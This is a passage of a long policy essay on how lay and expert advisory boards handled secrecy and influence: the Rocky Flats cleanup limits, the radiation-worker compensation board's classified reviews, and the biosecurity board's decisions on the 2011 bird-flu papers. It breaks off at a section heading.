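| Plutonium limit (picocuries per gram) | Who proposed or set it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | Citizen board | Background level, once technology allowed |
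| 10 or less | Institute for Energy and Environmental Research, a think tank | A farmer living on the site and eating food grown there |
| 35 | RAC, for the board | A dose of 15 millirem a year |
| 50, in the top three feet | The department and regulators, 2003 | Cancer risk to a refuge worker |
| 651, at any depth | The department and regulators, 1996 | Interim ceiling in the cleanup agreement |

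The agencies aimed for roughly the middle of the range of cancer risk that the federal Superfund program accepts, from 1 extra case in 10,000 people to 1 in a million. Moore writes that the department and its contractor, Kaiser-Hill, had also agreed with Congress in 1995 to finish by a fixed date for a fixed sum. Of the roughly $7 billion total, $473 million was for cleaning soil and water. The revised plan could not cost more than the 1996 plan, so cleaning the surface more thoroughly meant leaving more plutonium deeper down.

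Members of the public did not know about the spending cap when the talks began. The department set up a focus group in the summer of 2000 that met twice a month for 22 months, three or four hours at a time. According to Moore, the group had been meeting for a year before an official disclosed the cap. The same official compared the effect on some members to "throwing a dead rat on the table". Moore opposed the final plan, so he is not a neutral witness, but he took part in all these discussions. If he is right, the most important information the department withheld was the spending cap. Residents who had known about it from the start could have spent that year lobbying Congress.

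The FBI raided Rocky Flats in 1989 to look for environmental crimes, and a grand jury spent two and a half years on the evidence. The case ended in a settlement, and the jury's report stayed sealed. Moore's group also tried and failed to get the documents released to the regulators and the public. The jury's foreman claimed in a 2004 book that the cleanup was ignoring contamination that the investigation had found. Without the documents, nobody outside could check the claim. A security clearance would not have helped, because a court kept the documents secret.

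The surface limit fell by 92 percent after a review that the board had demanded. With the agencies' earlier position also on record, this is about as strong as evidence of influence gets in this field. RAC says that its recommendations became the basis for the cleanup. Moore says that the agencies ignored the focus group, and that 86 percent of those who commented on the revised plan rejected it. GAO's *Nuclear Cleanup of Rocky Flats* (2006) takes a middle position, finding that the final remedies included several recommendations from independent consultants but that disagreements and concerns remained.

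The board and its reviewer seem to have changed where the contractor removed plutonium, without getting more money for the job. Whether residents gained depends on how long the refuge lasts. The dust visitors breathe comes mostly from the surface, so while the land remains a refuge, it is much safer at 50 than at 651. F. Ward Whicker, a radioecologist at Colorado State University, and colleagues praised the plan in *Science* for protecting health while avoiding environmental damage and huge costs. Moore replied that plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, and that animals or builders will eventually dig there. Any legal restriction on land seems unlikely to last even a tenth of that time.

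The contractor finished in October 2005, well ahead of expectations. GAO put the total at about $10 billion, including long-term obligations such as pensions, and about $630 million in fees for the contractor. GAO listed the contractor's financial incentive to finish quickly as one of four reasons for the early completion. Moore says the department could not spend any of the savings on a deeper cleanup under the deal with Congress.

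GAO also found that the department had not independently checked the quality of the contractor's cleanup data, although the contractor's own controls were robust. The board's reviewer had worked out what the limit should be, but checking whether the soil met it would have needed another review.

### Were the boards captured?

Rocky Flats and Fernald were both closing, and neither town could hope for more weapons work. The critics who thought boosters had captured boards elsewhere meant sites with continuing missions, where they saw members using the boards to stay on good terms with the department.

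Fear of job cuts was only part of the explanation. People with money at stake are also the most likely to volunteer for years of meetings. Many residents with scientific training worked for the department or its contractors, and they could follow technical briefings that residents without that training could not. Bradbury and Branch saw the boards at Savannah River, Idaho and Oak Ridge as focused on technical questions, or as having that reputation, although the department had wanted advice on local values.

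Critics on the boards often left. Several activists told Weeks they had resigned partly because other members did not respect their views and partly because the experience was too stressful. She found that the department had not excluded activists, some of whom had helped found the boards, but had not worked hard to keep them on the more divided boards.

Consensus rules made this worse. Weeks drew on the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, who had studied town meetings in Vermont and argued that consensus works among people who share basic interests. When interests conflict, she argued, consensus favors the confident and well connected, and voting better protects everyone else. An opponent of nuclear weapons on a board with 20 people who work at the plant can block the group's statement and become unpopular, or sign it and fail to represent her own side. The board at Pantex split into opposing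 factions.

The members who insisted that they gave the department tough advice had a fair case. People who want a plant to stay open may also worry most about leaks, because they work there. In one survey, 70 percent of respondents around Savannah River thought residents should have the power to close facilities they believed were not operating properly, which suggests that jobs did not outweigh every safety concern. If a board's task is to reflect local opinion, a board in a town that favors the plant ought to favor it too, though this doesn't help people downstream, who face the risk without earning wages from the plant.

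To settle whether the boards were captured, a researcher would need to compare what boards at active and closing sites recommended and how often each opposed the department. The record of that advice is missing. The remaining evidence is the reputation of a few boards and the accounts of people who quit, who are bound to be more critical than those who stayed. Some boards were probably captured, but some of what critics called capture was probably ordinary local opinion or deadlock between factions.

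### What gave a board leverage

The Hanford board was right about the failed BNFL contract for tank waste but did not stop it. During planning, the board asked about costs and feasibility and urged the department to keep a fallback option. In 1995 the board refused to endorse the plan, but the department went ahead. Officials were still defending the arrangement to the board just weeks before BNFL raised its price, and they had no alternative ready.

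Regulators could give a board's advice some force. Bradbury and Branch found that boards were stronger where state and federal regulators took an active part, because a regulator can write a board's concern into an agreement that binds the department. But this works only if the regulator is willing to disagree with the department. Moore says that a scientist employed by one of the two regulators at Rocky Flats took him aside and told him that the agencies were coordinating to address the public with one voice.

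Lawsuits helped the boards indirectly. Organizations outside the boards could sue, which gave the department a reason to listen to board members. A 1998 court settlement also required the department to create a $6.25 million fund for citizens' groups to do their own scientific and technical monitoring of the cleanup. This was more than 12 times what the Rocky Flats board got for its reviewer. Groups on the boards could therefore do more than write letters, which is partly why it mattered that Hanford's organizations later lost their seats.

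A board with its own money could ask questions that the department had not thought of or preferred to avoid. In a 2005 paper attached to Tuler's comment, Bradbury and Branch compared the department's boards with the Army's. Each of the department's boards had its own budget and usually a professional facilitator, and could issue advice as a group. The Army's boards had little money, and their members could advise only as individuals. Tuler argued that independent reviews are most useful where people distrust an agency, because residents who trust the review don't have to trust the agency. He wanted the boards to choose and manage the reviewers. That is roughly what happened at Rocky Flats, where a $500,000 review produced a new answer to a question on which the agencies planned to spend $473 million.

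Weeks suggested that representative boards might eventually get a veto over cleanup decisions, subject to appeal. The boards have remained advisory, and a review like the one at Rocky Flats would now cost more than the average board's annual budget.

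## Lay bodies admitted to confidential material

The citizen boards at the weapons sites relied on public documents and guided visits. A few other bodies have let lay members read nonpublic papers. The main example is the Advisory Board on Radiation and Worker Health, which Congress created in 2000 along with a program to compensate people who fell ill after nuclear weapons work. Its members include factory workers, scientists and doctors.

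The program covers more than 300 facilities and pays $150,000 plus medical costs for a cancer that radiation probably caused. For a typical claim, NIOSH estimates the worker's dose from old records, much as the Oak Ridge scientists did for that plant's neighbors. The Labor Department then calculates a probability of causation:

probability of causation = extra cancer risk from the dose ÷ (ordinary risk + extra risk from the dose)

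Officials use a value near the top of the uncertainty range, which favors the claimant, and the claim succeeds if that value is 50 percent or more. Suppose a retired machinist had an ordinary risk of 4 in 1,000 and his dose added 3 in 1,000. The result is 3 ÷ 7, or 43 percent, so his claim fails. If NIOSH had missed a third of his dose, the correct result would be about 53 percent, enough for his claim to succeed.

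When the records are too poor to estimate workers' doses, the government can add a whole group of workers to the Special Exposure Cohort. Members who worked 250 days and developed one of 22 listed cancers receive compensation without a dose estimate, as the workers' group Cold War Patriots explained in *Advisory Board Plans for In-Person Meeting in Oak Ridge* (2019). Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures for Adding Classes of Employees to the Cohort*, workers petition, NIOSH evaluates the petition, the Board advises and the secretary of health and human services decides. The Board therefore usually has to consider whether anyone can estimate the doses accurately enough, and some of the evidence is secret.

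### Workers with a right to apply for clearances

The law requires a balance of scientific, medical and worker perspectives. NIOSH's *Advisory Board on Radiation and Worker Health* page describes the worker members. Josie Beach was a nuclear chemical operator at Hanford. Bradley Clawson handled spent reactor fuel in Idaho, including fuel from Three Mile Island. David Pompa spent 41 years at the Pantex weapons plant in Texas, where he was a union representative. They are lay members because they sit as workers rather than specialists, but they know far more about radiation than the nun on the Cambridge board or the pastor on the Oak Ridge panel did. Their colleagues include physicians, a health physicist and Paul Ziemer, who was an assistant secretary of energy from 1990 to 1993.

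Board members do not vote on sites to which they have ties. This keeps the person who knows a plant best out of the decision, but a fuel handler from Idaho who reviews Pantex understands the kind of work and doesn't depend on the plant's managers.

The U.S. Code section *Advisory Board on Radiation and Worker Health* requires the energy secretary to let the Board's members, staff and contractors apply for security clearances. The secretary should decide within 180 days of receiving a completed application. The department must tell Congress each year how many people applied and how many it turned down. It must also give the Board and its contractors any information the Board considers relevant, including Restricted Data.

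The last of these duties is the most unusual, because it lets the Board, rather than the official holding a file, judge the need to know. But the department must provide access only "in accordance with law", so its security rules still apply. According to the Department of Energy's *Security Plan for the Energy Employees Occupational Illness Compensation Program* (2009), a clearance can easily take a year. Weapons data may need a further approval, which the department's nuclear security agency grants one year at a time.

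### The conditions of silence

The security plan sets the terms for NIOSH staff and contractors, and it extends them to Board members. These are the main ones:

- A member who leaves the Board loses the clearance, unless other work for the department justifies it.
- Interviews likely to touch on secrets take place in secure rooms with a cleared interviewer, and nobody may record them.
- Notes taken at an active plant go to its classification office before they leave the site. Classification officers also review draft reports, and nobody may change a final report once they have cleared it.
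- Anyone who publishes something the department has ruled secret faces a security inquiry and possible penalties. Anyone who relies on a ruling is safe, even if the department later changes its mind.

Reports built entirely from unclassified sources also go through review. NIOSH's (2009) procedure for its own staff explains that combining several harmless documents can produce a sensitive one. According to NIOSH's *Handling Sensitive Data*, the review also covers interviews and meeting minutes.

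When reviewers find a secret in a draft, the department offers replacement wording that makes the same point without it. This helps lay members, who would otherwise get back a redacted page and have to guess what they may say. But the department ran the plants that made the workers ill, and this gives it influence over how the Board describes them.

### Secret data at the Iowa plant

From 1949 to 1974, workers on Line 1 of the Iowa Army Ammunition Plant in Burlington assembled nuclear weapons. Some of them, or their survivors, petitioned to join the Special Exposure Cohort. NIOSH concluded that it could estimate their doses, but only by using classified facts about the radioactive materials and processes on the line. It could not publish those facts and expected claimants not to believe estimates they could not examine, so it doubted that the classified data were a workable basis for the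 estimates. In 1995 NIOSH had declined to use classified data in its K-25 cancer study for much the same reason.

The Board met in St. Louis on February 9, 2005, and voted to recommend adding the Iowa workers. In the transcript of the Advisory Board on Radiation and Worker Health's *Twenty-Ninth Meeting* (2005), held by telephone that April, Ziemer, then the chair, explained that the recommendation had rested mainly on transparency, meaning whether NIOSH could make its calculations public. On February 14, the Energy Department told NIOSH that the revised site profile, which describes a plant's radiation sources and monitoring, contained nothing secret. The revision had existed before the vote, but Ziemer said no member had seen it because the classification review was not finished. Taulbee (2005), in *Supplement to IAAP SEC Petition Evaluation Report*, also wrote that the department had not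 yet reviewed the profile when the Board deliberated.

NIOSH released the profile on March 14. Ziemer held back a letter that was ready to go to the health secretary. Sending it would have started the time limit for the secretary's decision, and the letter relied on a secrecy problem that the department had just resolved for the years after 1962. He acknowledged that some members disagreed with him.

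Michael Gibson, who led a union local in Miamisburg, Ohio, asked Ziemer to go through the dates for the public. Former Iowa workers, survivors and congressional staff on the line heard that the department had cleared the document five days after the Board voted, and that the Board did not learn of it for another month. Gibson needed no security clearance or training in physics to ask about this. The episode also exposed a gap in the members' right to request any relevant information, since they could not ask for a document they did not know existed.

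Lewis Wade, the NIOSH adviser who was the Board's federal officer, had already ordered a review of the new profile from SC&A, the Board's technical contractor. He had rushed Q clearances for two of the reviewers because they would probably need classified material. Wade had not consulted the Board members, who thought of SC&A as their own contractor. He apologized and said they could cancel the order. Under his arrangement, the two specialists would see the classified material, and the worker members would judge whatever the specialists could report.

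The Board considered the petition again at its *Thirtieth Meeting* (2005) in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, on April 26. It sent its submission on May 18, according to the Department of Labor's *Processing Claims for Iowa Army Ammunition Plant SEC Class, 1949* (2005). The health secretary added the workers to the SEC two days later, according to HHS's *Final Effect of Designation of a Class of Employees* (2005). HHS's *Designation of a Class of Employees* (2005) defines the class as everyone who worked on Line 1 for at least 250 days between March 1949 and the end of 1974.

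It is unclear how much of this the Board caused. NIOSH had raised the problem of secret estimates before the members voted, so officials were not reversing themselves on that point. But the class ran to 1974, and secrecy was no longer a reason to include the years after 1962. Ziemer had said in April that the Board had not fully examined the quality of the later data, because transparency had seemed to override everything else. Doubts about that quality may be why the later years were included.

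In Iowa, secrecy weakened the government's position, because the workers could argue that if officials would not show their calculations, they should pay compensation without them. This gave even workers who wanted to know what they had been exposed to a reason to hope that the records stayed closed until the vote. The department could also defeat the argument by clearing a single document for release.

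### Classified files on Pantex

Residents on the cleanup board at Pantex could not discuss how crews handled warheads, but the workers' Board could study past handling because radiation doses depended on it.

After collecting monitoring data and interviewing staff, NIOSH initially found no part of the Pantex workforce whose doses it could not estimate. The Board gave the question to a work group. The Advisory Board on Radiation and Worker Health's *Work Group on Pantex Plant* (2011) lists Clawson as its leader and Beach, Phillip Schofield and Robert Presley, an engineer from the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, as its other members.

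In August 2011, Clawson opened a public session by saying that the members had gathered in Germantown, Maryland, to review classified documents. He added that this "wasn't really a Work Group meeting", according to the transcript from the Advisory Board on Radiation and Worker Health. The distinction mattered because the open-meeting rules cover deliberation but not fact-gathering. He also said that NIOSH and SC&A had visited sites and collected more documents. His opening remarks did not describe the contents of the Germantown files.

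The work group's slides for the full Advisory Board on Radiation and Worker Health that month were much more informative. In them, the work group asked the Board to act on exposure to depleted uranium from 1958 through 1983, when crews were taking apart a weapon called the W28. NIOSH proposed to estimate thorium intake by assuming that workers took in 2 percent as much thorium as uranium. The slides also listed complaints from the petitioners, who thought the plant had monitored too few people and worried about tritium leaks and where workers had worn their radiation badges.

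Someone without a clearance could follow most of this. For example, a widow in Amarillo would learn which material, years and job were in dispute, and could ask her husband's former coworkers about the dust, but she could not find out whether anything in the Germantown files counted against her claim.

The transcript of the Board's *93rd Meeting* (2013) records its July 2013 votes. EECAP's *Pantex Plant Information*, a page on a website for claimants, lists the Labor Department circulars on the resulting classes.

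| Years at Pantex | NIOSH's original finding | The Board | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951–1957 | Doses can be estimated | Voted unanimously against a class, 2013 | Class added later |
| 1958–1983 | Doses can be estimated | Work group asked for action, 2011 | Class added |
| 1984–1991 | Doses can be estimated | Voted unanimously for a class, 2013 | Class added |

This is strong evidence that the review made a difference, because NIOSH's first position is on record and the government later abandoned it as it applied to 1958 through 1991. The petitioners, SC&A and NIOSH's own staff did much of the work, so the members don't deserve all the credit.

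In the case in the first row, the Board agreed with NIOSH in 2013 that workers from 1951 to 1957 should not form a class. The chair, James Melius, recalled that there had been very little exposure in those years. The government later added them anyway. Either new evidence emerged or Board members with access to classified files had reached the wrong conclusion.

### What the Board's advice was worth

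The Board voted for some groups of workers and against others. At the same 2013 meeting, it backed NIOSH by 16 votes to 0 against a second class at a company called Baker Brothers. It also voted to add everyone who had worked at the Fernald plant in Ohio from 1954 through 1967, because NIOSH lacked the information to estimate how much thorium they had taken in.

SC&A's work could also affect individual claims. According to Cold War Patriots, SC&A found that using a different international table of radiation data for the Carborundum site raised the probability of causation by 2 percent, which could decide the claim of someone just short of 50 percent.

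Officials who controlled spending noticed the effect of the added classes. In *The Energy Employees Occupational Illness Compensation Program Act*, Miller (2006) told a House subcommittee about a White House budget office memo that set out options for approving fewer classes to contain the cost of benefits. Miller worked for the Government Accountability Project, which defends whistleblowers, so he was not neutral. Still, the budget office would have had little reason to look for ways to approve fewer classes if petitions had been failing.

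The Advisory Board on Radiation and Worker Health also cost more than most lay bodies. Its 2008 charter put its operating cost at about $4.4 million a year, excluding staff, which is more than the 2026 budget for all eight cleanup boards combined.

### The Board in 2026

The Board is working again after some difficult years. After Melius died in 2018, the White House did not appoint a new chair for at least a year. In October 2024, the Board's online system for tracking reviews had only recently come back into use, and Beach said document entry was a couple of years behind.

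The transcript of the Advisory Board on Radiation and Worker Health's *Meeting #160* (2024) shows that two members, Pompa and the physician Arthur Frank, could listen that autumn but not take part. Nobody at the meeting gave the reason. Ziemer said that one member of a work group had been barred from its discussions, and called it "sort of censorship". He thought the problem had been solved, but the federal officer corrected him. Clawson had held back his group's conclusions about the Savannah River plant because of the restriction. Another member, James Lockey, had read a letter from the health department's lawyers several times and still wanted them to explain what members could do outside official sessions.

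The Board held its 162nd meeting in December 2025 (Advisory Board on Radiation and Worker Health, 2025), so it had met at most once in the previous 14 months. Minutes of the *163rd Meeting* (2026), in February, list 13 members, including Pompa, Frank and four people who were not listed in 2024. The CDC (2026), NIOSH's parent agency, announced an all-day public meeting for April, and the Board scheduled *Meeting #166* (2026) for June. The Board also planned to meet in Tampa in late August, according to *Federal Advisory Board on Radiation and Worker Health to Convene* (2026), an article by the training company Learn Laws. EECAP (2026) has posted material that a petitioners' representative gave the Board on August 26, so the meeting evidently took place.

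One open case is the Pinellas plant in Florida, which made weapon components. The work group was considering a review of classified documents and more worker interviews, according to EECAP's *Pinellas ABRWH Transcript Digest* (2026). Clearances therefore still matter to the Board's work.

The Board's future is less certain. PRIA's *CDC Renews Advisory Board Charter on Radiation Worker Health* (2026), a notice from a policy-tracking service, gives March 22, 2028, as the end of the current charter. Learn Laws reports that under a presidential order the Board ends on September 30, 2027, unless the president continues it. The earlier date is safer to plan for. A president who let the Board lapse would have to reconcile that with a statute under which the president "shall" establish it.

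### Bids to destroy chemical weapons

Trade secrets and contract bids raise a similar but less serious problem. After people living near chemical weapons stockpiles objected to incinerators, Congress told the Defense Department in 1996 to demonstrate at least two alternatives to burning the weapons. In 1997 the department brought together residents, activists, regulators and officials, who worked out criteria for judging the alternatives.

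Companies then competed to have their technologies tested, and their proposals were confidential. Four members of the dialogue formed a Citizens' Advisory Technical Team, which reportedly read the proposals under a promise of confidentiality, with help from a technical consultant. They could report on whether officials had applied the agreed criteria fairly, but not on what a particular company had offered.

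Secrecy was easier to accept here than in a weapons case because everyone in the dialogue knew the criteria, and bids lose most of their sensitivity once the competition is over. The program's two remaining sites, in Colorado and Kentucky, used chemical neutralization instead of incineration and finished destroying their stockpiles in 2023. The residents' campaign and Congress deserve most of the credit for the choice of neutralization, and the team's contribution is hard to separate from theirs.

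### Local committees in Sweden and France

Sweden's Nuclear Activities Act of 1984 requires the operator of a nuclear plant to give the local safety board the information and documents it requests and to let members into the plant. The government appoints the members, who are mostly local politicians nominated by the municipalities. They follow the plant's safety work and emergency planning and inform residents, but they cannot give orders. The American cleanup boards have no comparable legal right to a contractor's documents. The Swedish boards, however, deal with civilian power stations, where the sensitive material is mostly about security and business.

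France has separate commissions for civilian plants and for secret sites that serve the armed forces. Local information commissions at civilian plants can commission their own expert studies under a 2006 law. The prefect, who represents the national government in the area, chairs the commissions at secret sites. These commissions do not receive defense secrets, so their members are in much the same position as members of the American cleanup boards, though officials have even more influence over the agenda.

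### Is access worth the silence?

The case for accepting access is strongest at Pantex. Without clearances, the work group would have had to take an agency's word that the secret records supported the agency's estimates. Cleared members can also find out what to ask for, as the Oak Ridge panel's did in the 1990s. A union operator who says she has read the file and found the estimate unsupported will probably persuade other workers more easily than an official would.

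A cleared member can't tell claimants the restricted reasons for her conclusions, and over time she may come to share the assumptions of the officials who brief her. No survey seems to have asked claimants whether clearance makes them trust members more or less, so the claim that secrecy separates members from workers rests mostly on reasoning.

The usefulness of cleared members depends largely on what the body has to deliver. The Board mainly recommends whether to add a class, and it can publish that recommendation in full. A Line 1 worker who receives $150,000 does not need to see the process data. Residents at Rocky Flats needed the reasoning, so a cleared member who could tell them only that the soil limit was too high would have been of little use.

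The Board's silence also does little harm to workers whose class it accepts, but workers whose class it rejects have to trust members who may be unable to explain the decision. A rejection can be wrong, as the case of the Pantex workers of 1951 to 1957 shows.

People outside the Board partly make up for this, because they can say whatever they find. Denise DeGarmo, who represents the Pinellas petitioners, gave the Board a large body of records. She felt she had to deny "categorically" ever receiving classified information, and said her sources included the National Archives and documents released under the Freedom of Information Act. A petitioner for Rocky Flats pointed NIOSH to five boxes of papers at Los Alamos. NIOSH found one relevant document in them, which the Energy Department then held for classification review. A lay body with cleared members still needs to hear from people like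 these in open session.

The events of 2024 suggest that secrecy rules may not be the main threat to a lay member's ability to speak, because a clearance does not protect a member against the agency that runs the Board's meetings. Pompa had worked in a weapons plant for four decades, and there is no sign that he had mishandled a secret, but he still had to sit through a meeting in silence.

The statute requires the Energy Department to report how many clearances it refuses, but not how many passages reviewers strike from the Board's reports or reword. Requiring that second count would be a modest reform, and it would help claimants judge the arrangement for themselves by showing more directly how much the members wanted to say but could not.

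## The US biosecurity board and dual-use research, 2004–2026

Workers on the radiation board could read classified files because Congress wanted people from the plants to help check the government's dose estimates. In biology, the government gave its secret briefings to specialists. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advises on dual-use research, which is legitimate research whose results could be misused to cause serious harm. Its charter does not reserve a seat for a member of the public.

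Biologists and officials grew more worried about dual-use research after someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and senators in the fall of 2001, killing five people. In 2004 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* and recommended a national advisory board. Parker (2023), who chaired the board, placed that report directly before the board's creation in the history he gave Congress. The Department of Health and Human Services set up the board in 2004, and its first listed meeting was in June 2005.

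The council preferred self-restraint to classification. Researchers, funders and journals would decide what to hold back, and a board of experts would advise them. This helps explain why the government chose scientists for the board, since a virologist is more likely to accept advice from someone who understands her work. But people who live near a laboratory also have an interest in what it does, and the plan gave them no part in these decisions.

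### "Public perspective" as a field of expertise

The health secretary appoints the voting members, up to 25 of them, and NIH provides the staff. HHS's *Charter National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity*, which took effect in April 2012, differs from the charter of April 2024 in several ways:

| | 2012 charter | 2024 charter |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Dual-use biological research | Biosafety and biosecurity of biomedical research, including dual-use work |
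| Security clearance | Secret or higher for every member | Not mentioned |
| Reserved voting seat | One member of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee | None |
| "Public Perspective" | One of 25 optional fields | Last of 21 optional fields |
| Yearly cost, without staff | $152,798 | $147,127 |
| Staff support | 4 full-time equivalents | 0.2 |

All voting members serve as experts, so a person appointed for her "public perspective" would also serve as an expert. She would not represent a town or a union, and no outside group could replace her if she stopped asking hard questions.

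Under the 2012 charter, nonscientists had one other way onto the board, through a seat reserved for the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. That committee had included nonscientists since 1978, so the secretary could have given the seat to one of them. The 2024 charter has no such seat. It allows for a fifth of one staff member's time, about a day a week, to support the board, which is supposed to meet three times a year.

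The rosters don't identify which members, if any, supplied the public perspective, but job titles give some clues. In 2012 the board included Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge. On a roster from about 2016, 20 of the 22 voting members had doctorates in science, medicine or veterinary medicine. The other two were Christine Grant, a law graduate who ran a diagnostic test company, and Susan Wolf, a professor of law and medicine who worked on bioethics. The 16 members whom NSABB (2022) listed in its February minutes included a philosopher, a retired Merck executive and Harvard's chief research compliance officer. Shannon Benjamin knew the work from inside because she managed safety at Boston University's high-containment laboratory.

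None of them was a lay member in the way that the pastor at Oak Ridge or the weapons plants' pipefitters and machinists were, though Ehrlich probably came closest. A judge or an ethicist can ask useful questions from outside a field, but the government chose these people for their professional standing.

The health department does reserve such a seat on another committee. *Apply To Become a Part of the National Biodefense Science Board (NBSB)*, a notice from the department's preparedness office (ASPR), describes a board of 13 voting members, one of whom must come from an organization representing health care consumers. Applications are open from October 22 to November 22, 2026. The board advises on preparing for emergencies, not on whether dangerous research should go ahead.

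### Two papers on bird flu

In the fall of 2011 the biosecurity board reviewed two unpublished papers on H5N1, a bird flu that rarely infects people but often kills those it does infect. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands had submitted one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin had submitted the other to *Nature*. Both teams, with NIH funding, had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people.

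Members read the manuscripts and later explained their reasoning in NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). They thought health officials needed the main result, because until then nobody had been sure that this virus could adapt to spread among mammals. They also thought the details would let other people make such a virus. In December 2011 they recommended that the journals publish both papers without the details that someone could directly misuse.

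The board also wanted a way to get the missing details to people who had a legitimate need for them, such as health officials tracking the virus, but none existed. By the spring, officials had concluded that they could not develop one quickly, if at all, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012).

Unlike classified documents, the flu papers came with no established rules for access. Somebody would have had to decide which scientists abroad could read the withheld details, how they should store them and what would happen if someone leaked them. The board noted that many of the unanswered questions were legal. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers who thought the government should never have funded the research, told Scientific American that "information that's not born classified can't be reborn as classified" (*Biosecurity Board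 Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*). He expected the withheld details to leak online anyway.

At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, the researchers presented unpublished data and clarified their claims. They then revised both papers. The health department called the biosecurity board back for a closed session on March 29 and 30.

This time the members had a good deal of information. They read the revised papers, questioned the authors, and heard from flu experts, journal editors, public health officials and security experts, some from other countries. They also received unpublished data on how the virus was spreading and a classified security briefing.

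The board voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. The majority thought Fouchier's revised paper did not give enough information for someone to misuse it in the near term. They also thought that surveillance teams could use the data, and worried that other countries would see the United States as hiding health information from them. The six dissenters thought the paper was "immediately and directly enabling". They doubted that existing surveillance could make much use of the findings, and feared that teams might look for the mutations found in the laboratory and miss the ones that mattered in nature.

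The board published both positions side by side. This was better than the Hanford board's consensus rule, which had left the public with no advice when members disagreed about grout. But readers still could not tell who was right. Eighteen people had read the same papers, heard the same briefing and reached opposite conclusions on a factual question, and the evidence that might have settled it was in the details that some of them wanted to withhold.

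The failure to build a system for sharing sensitive findings probably affected the vote. In December the members could support partial publication because they assumed health officials would receive whatever the journals left out. In March they could only recommend publishing Fouchier's findings or keeping them from everyone, including the people trying to stop a pandemic. Both the majority and the minority told the government that it urgently needed a way to share such findings.

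The government accepted the board's advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The board had no power over either journal, but its first recommendation delayed publication for months and gave the authors a reason to revise. It also urged the government to identify risky projects early, before manuscripts were ready to publish. The government had just released a policy requiring federal agencies to look for dual-use concerns in the research they funded.

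### Osterholm's letter

Michael Osterholm, who directed an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota, was one of the six dissenters. Two weeks after the vote, someone leaked a six-page letter he had written to Amy Patterson, the NIH official to whom the board reported. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) described his complaints. (Osterholm's center publishes CIDRAP News, which also reported NIH's side at length.)

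Osterholm wrote that NIH had chosen an agenda and speakers "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". He did not suggest a sinister motive. He thought officials had been more interested in getting the government out of a dilemma than in weighing risks and benefits. His main objections were these:

- The experts who told the board how easily others could repeat the work did the same kind of research themselves, and the board's decision would affect them.
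- Nobody involved in frontline control of the virus tested the claim that publication would help surveillance.
- The classified briefing was one of the most "incomplete" and "useless" he had ever heard. It did not deal with careless scientists who might repeat the experiments in unsafe laboratories.
- Fouchier had told the meeting about a further unpublished result, which meant that the board would soon face the same problem again.

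Patterson rejected these charges on April 25. She said officials had asked the board to assess revised papers with new data, not simply to reconsider its earlier view. NIH had sent members the draft agenda on March 21, eight days before the meeting, and found no comments from Osterholm and no record of his suggesting other experts. An official from the Department of Agriculture and a senior WHO official had covered surveillance and control. She wrote that "there was no 'right answer' towards which we sought to steer the committee", according to 660 CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012).

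Patterson was more convincing about the agenda. A member who has eight days to object and says nothing has a weak case for complaining afterward, although eight days is not long to find and invite other speakers. Osterholm had a stronger point about the experts' interests. Patterson answered that the board's own members were experts chosen for their impartiality. But a plant pathologist or a hospital physician still has to ask a flu virologist how hard a flu experiment would be to copy, and the virologists at the meeting had a stake in the answer.

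Outsiders could not judge the dispute about the briefing. Patterson said she was not allowed to discuss its contents, and that many members had told her it was thorough. Osterholm could say which subjects it had left out but not what it had covered. Cleared members of the radiation board faced the same restriction, but in this dispute it limited both sides.

NIH was also in an awkward position because it had funded both projects, arranged the board's meetings, and had to answer for the result. Collins (2012), in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, called the board an independent expert committee. Its members may well have been independent in their opinions, but they depended on NIH for their witnesses. The Department of Energy had similar control over what its cleanup boards heard, so the biosecurity board had a problem common among lay boards, despite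 its members' security clearances and doctorates.

Ehrlich, the retired judge, had also voted against publishing Fouchier's paper. She said Osterholm's letter raised "very valid points" that deserved further discussion. A judge has long practice in noticing when every witness has an interest in the question, and doing so takes no training in virology. The Cambridge review board had dealt with interested witnesses in 1976 by cross-examining experts from both sides. Osterholm proposed bringing in disinterested specialists, which was closer to what the Rocky Flats board did when it hired an independent reviewer.

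### The 2014–16 review

In 2014, after a series of laboratory accidents that included the discovery of old smallpox vials on NIH's campus, the White House paused federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious. Scientists call experiments that give an organism a new or stronger trait "gain-of-function" research, and most of them are harmless. The government asked the biosecurity board how to evaluate the risky ones.

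The board met six times between October 2014 and May 2016. It was considering types of experiment rather than two particular manuscripts, so it could do much more of its work in public. NIH also commissioned an independent study of risks and benefits. According to NSABB (2016), a White House official said at the May 2016 meeting that the public could keep sending comments after the board adopted its recommendations. Those comments could still reach the White House, which would write the final policy, but they could not change the board's advice.

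The board proposed the term "gain-of-function research of concern" for the small share of experiments that might produce a pathogen both highly contagious and highly dangerous to people. In 2017 the White House recommended that departments review such projects before funding them, and the health department set up a review group. Officials credited the board with contributing to both. This is evidence that the board helped shape the policy, but not that it changed anyone's mind, because the government had asked an open question and had no earlier position to abandon.

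The new review was much less open than the discussion that led to it. Officials on the health department's group read the research proposals, and the public learned little about who they were or how they reached their decisions. In 2023, GAO recommended that the department disclose the group's composition and expertise, and how it applied its criteria. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reported that the department had not done so by December 2025. The department told other federal bodies how many projects involved certain high-risk pathogens, what the risks were and how researchers would reduce them, but it did not routinely tell the public. Some of its officials told GAO they would support sharing general information.

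Some secrecy is reasonable. A published risk assessment could identify an experiment that someone might misuse, and a laboratory's security plan should stay private. There seems to be much less reason to keep the public from knowing what kinds of specialist sit on the review group.

### The second review, 2020–23

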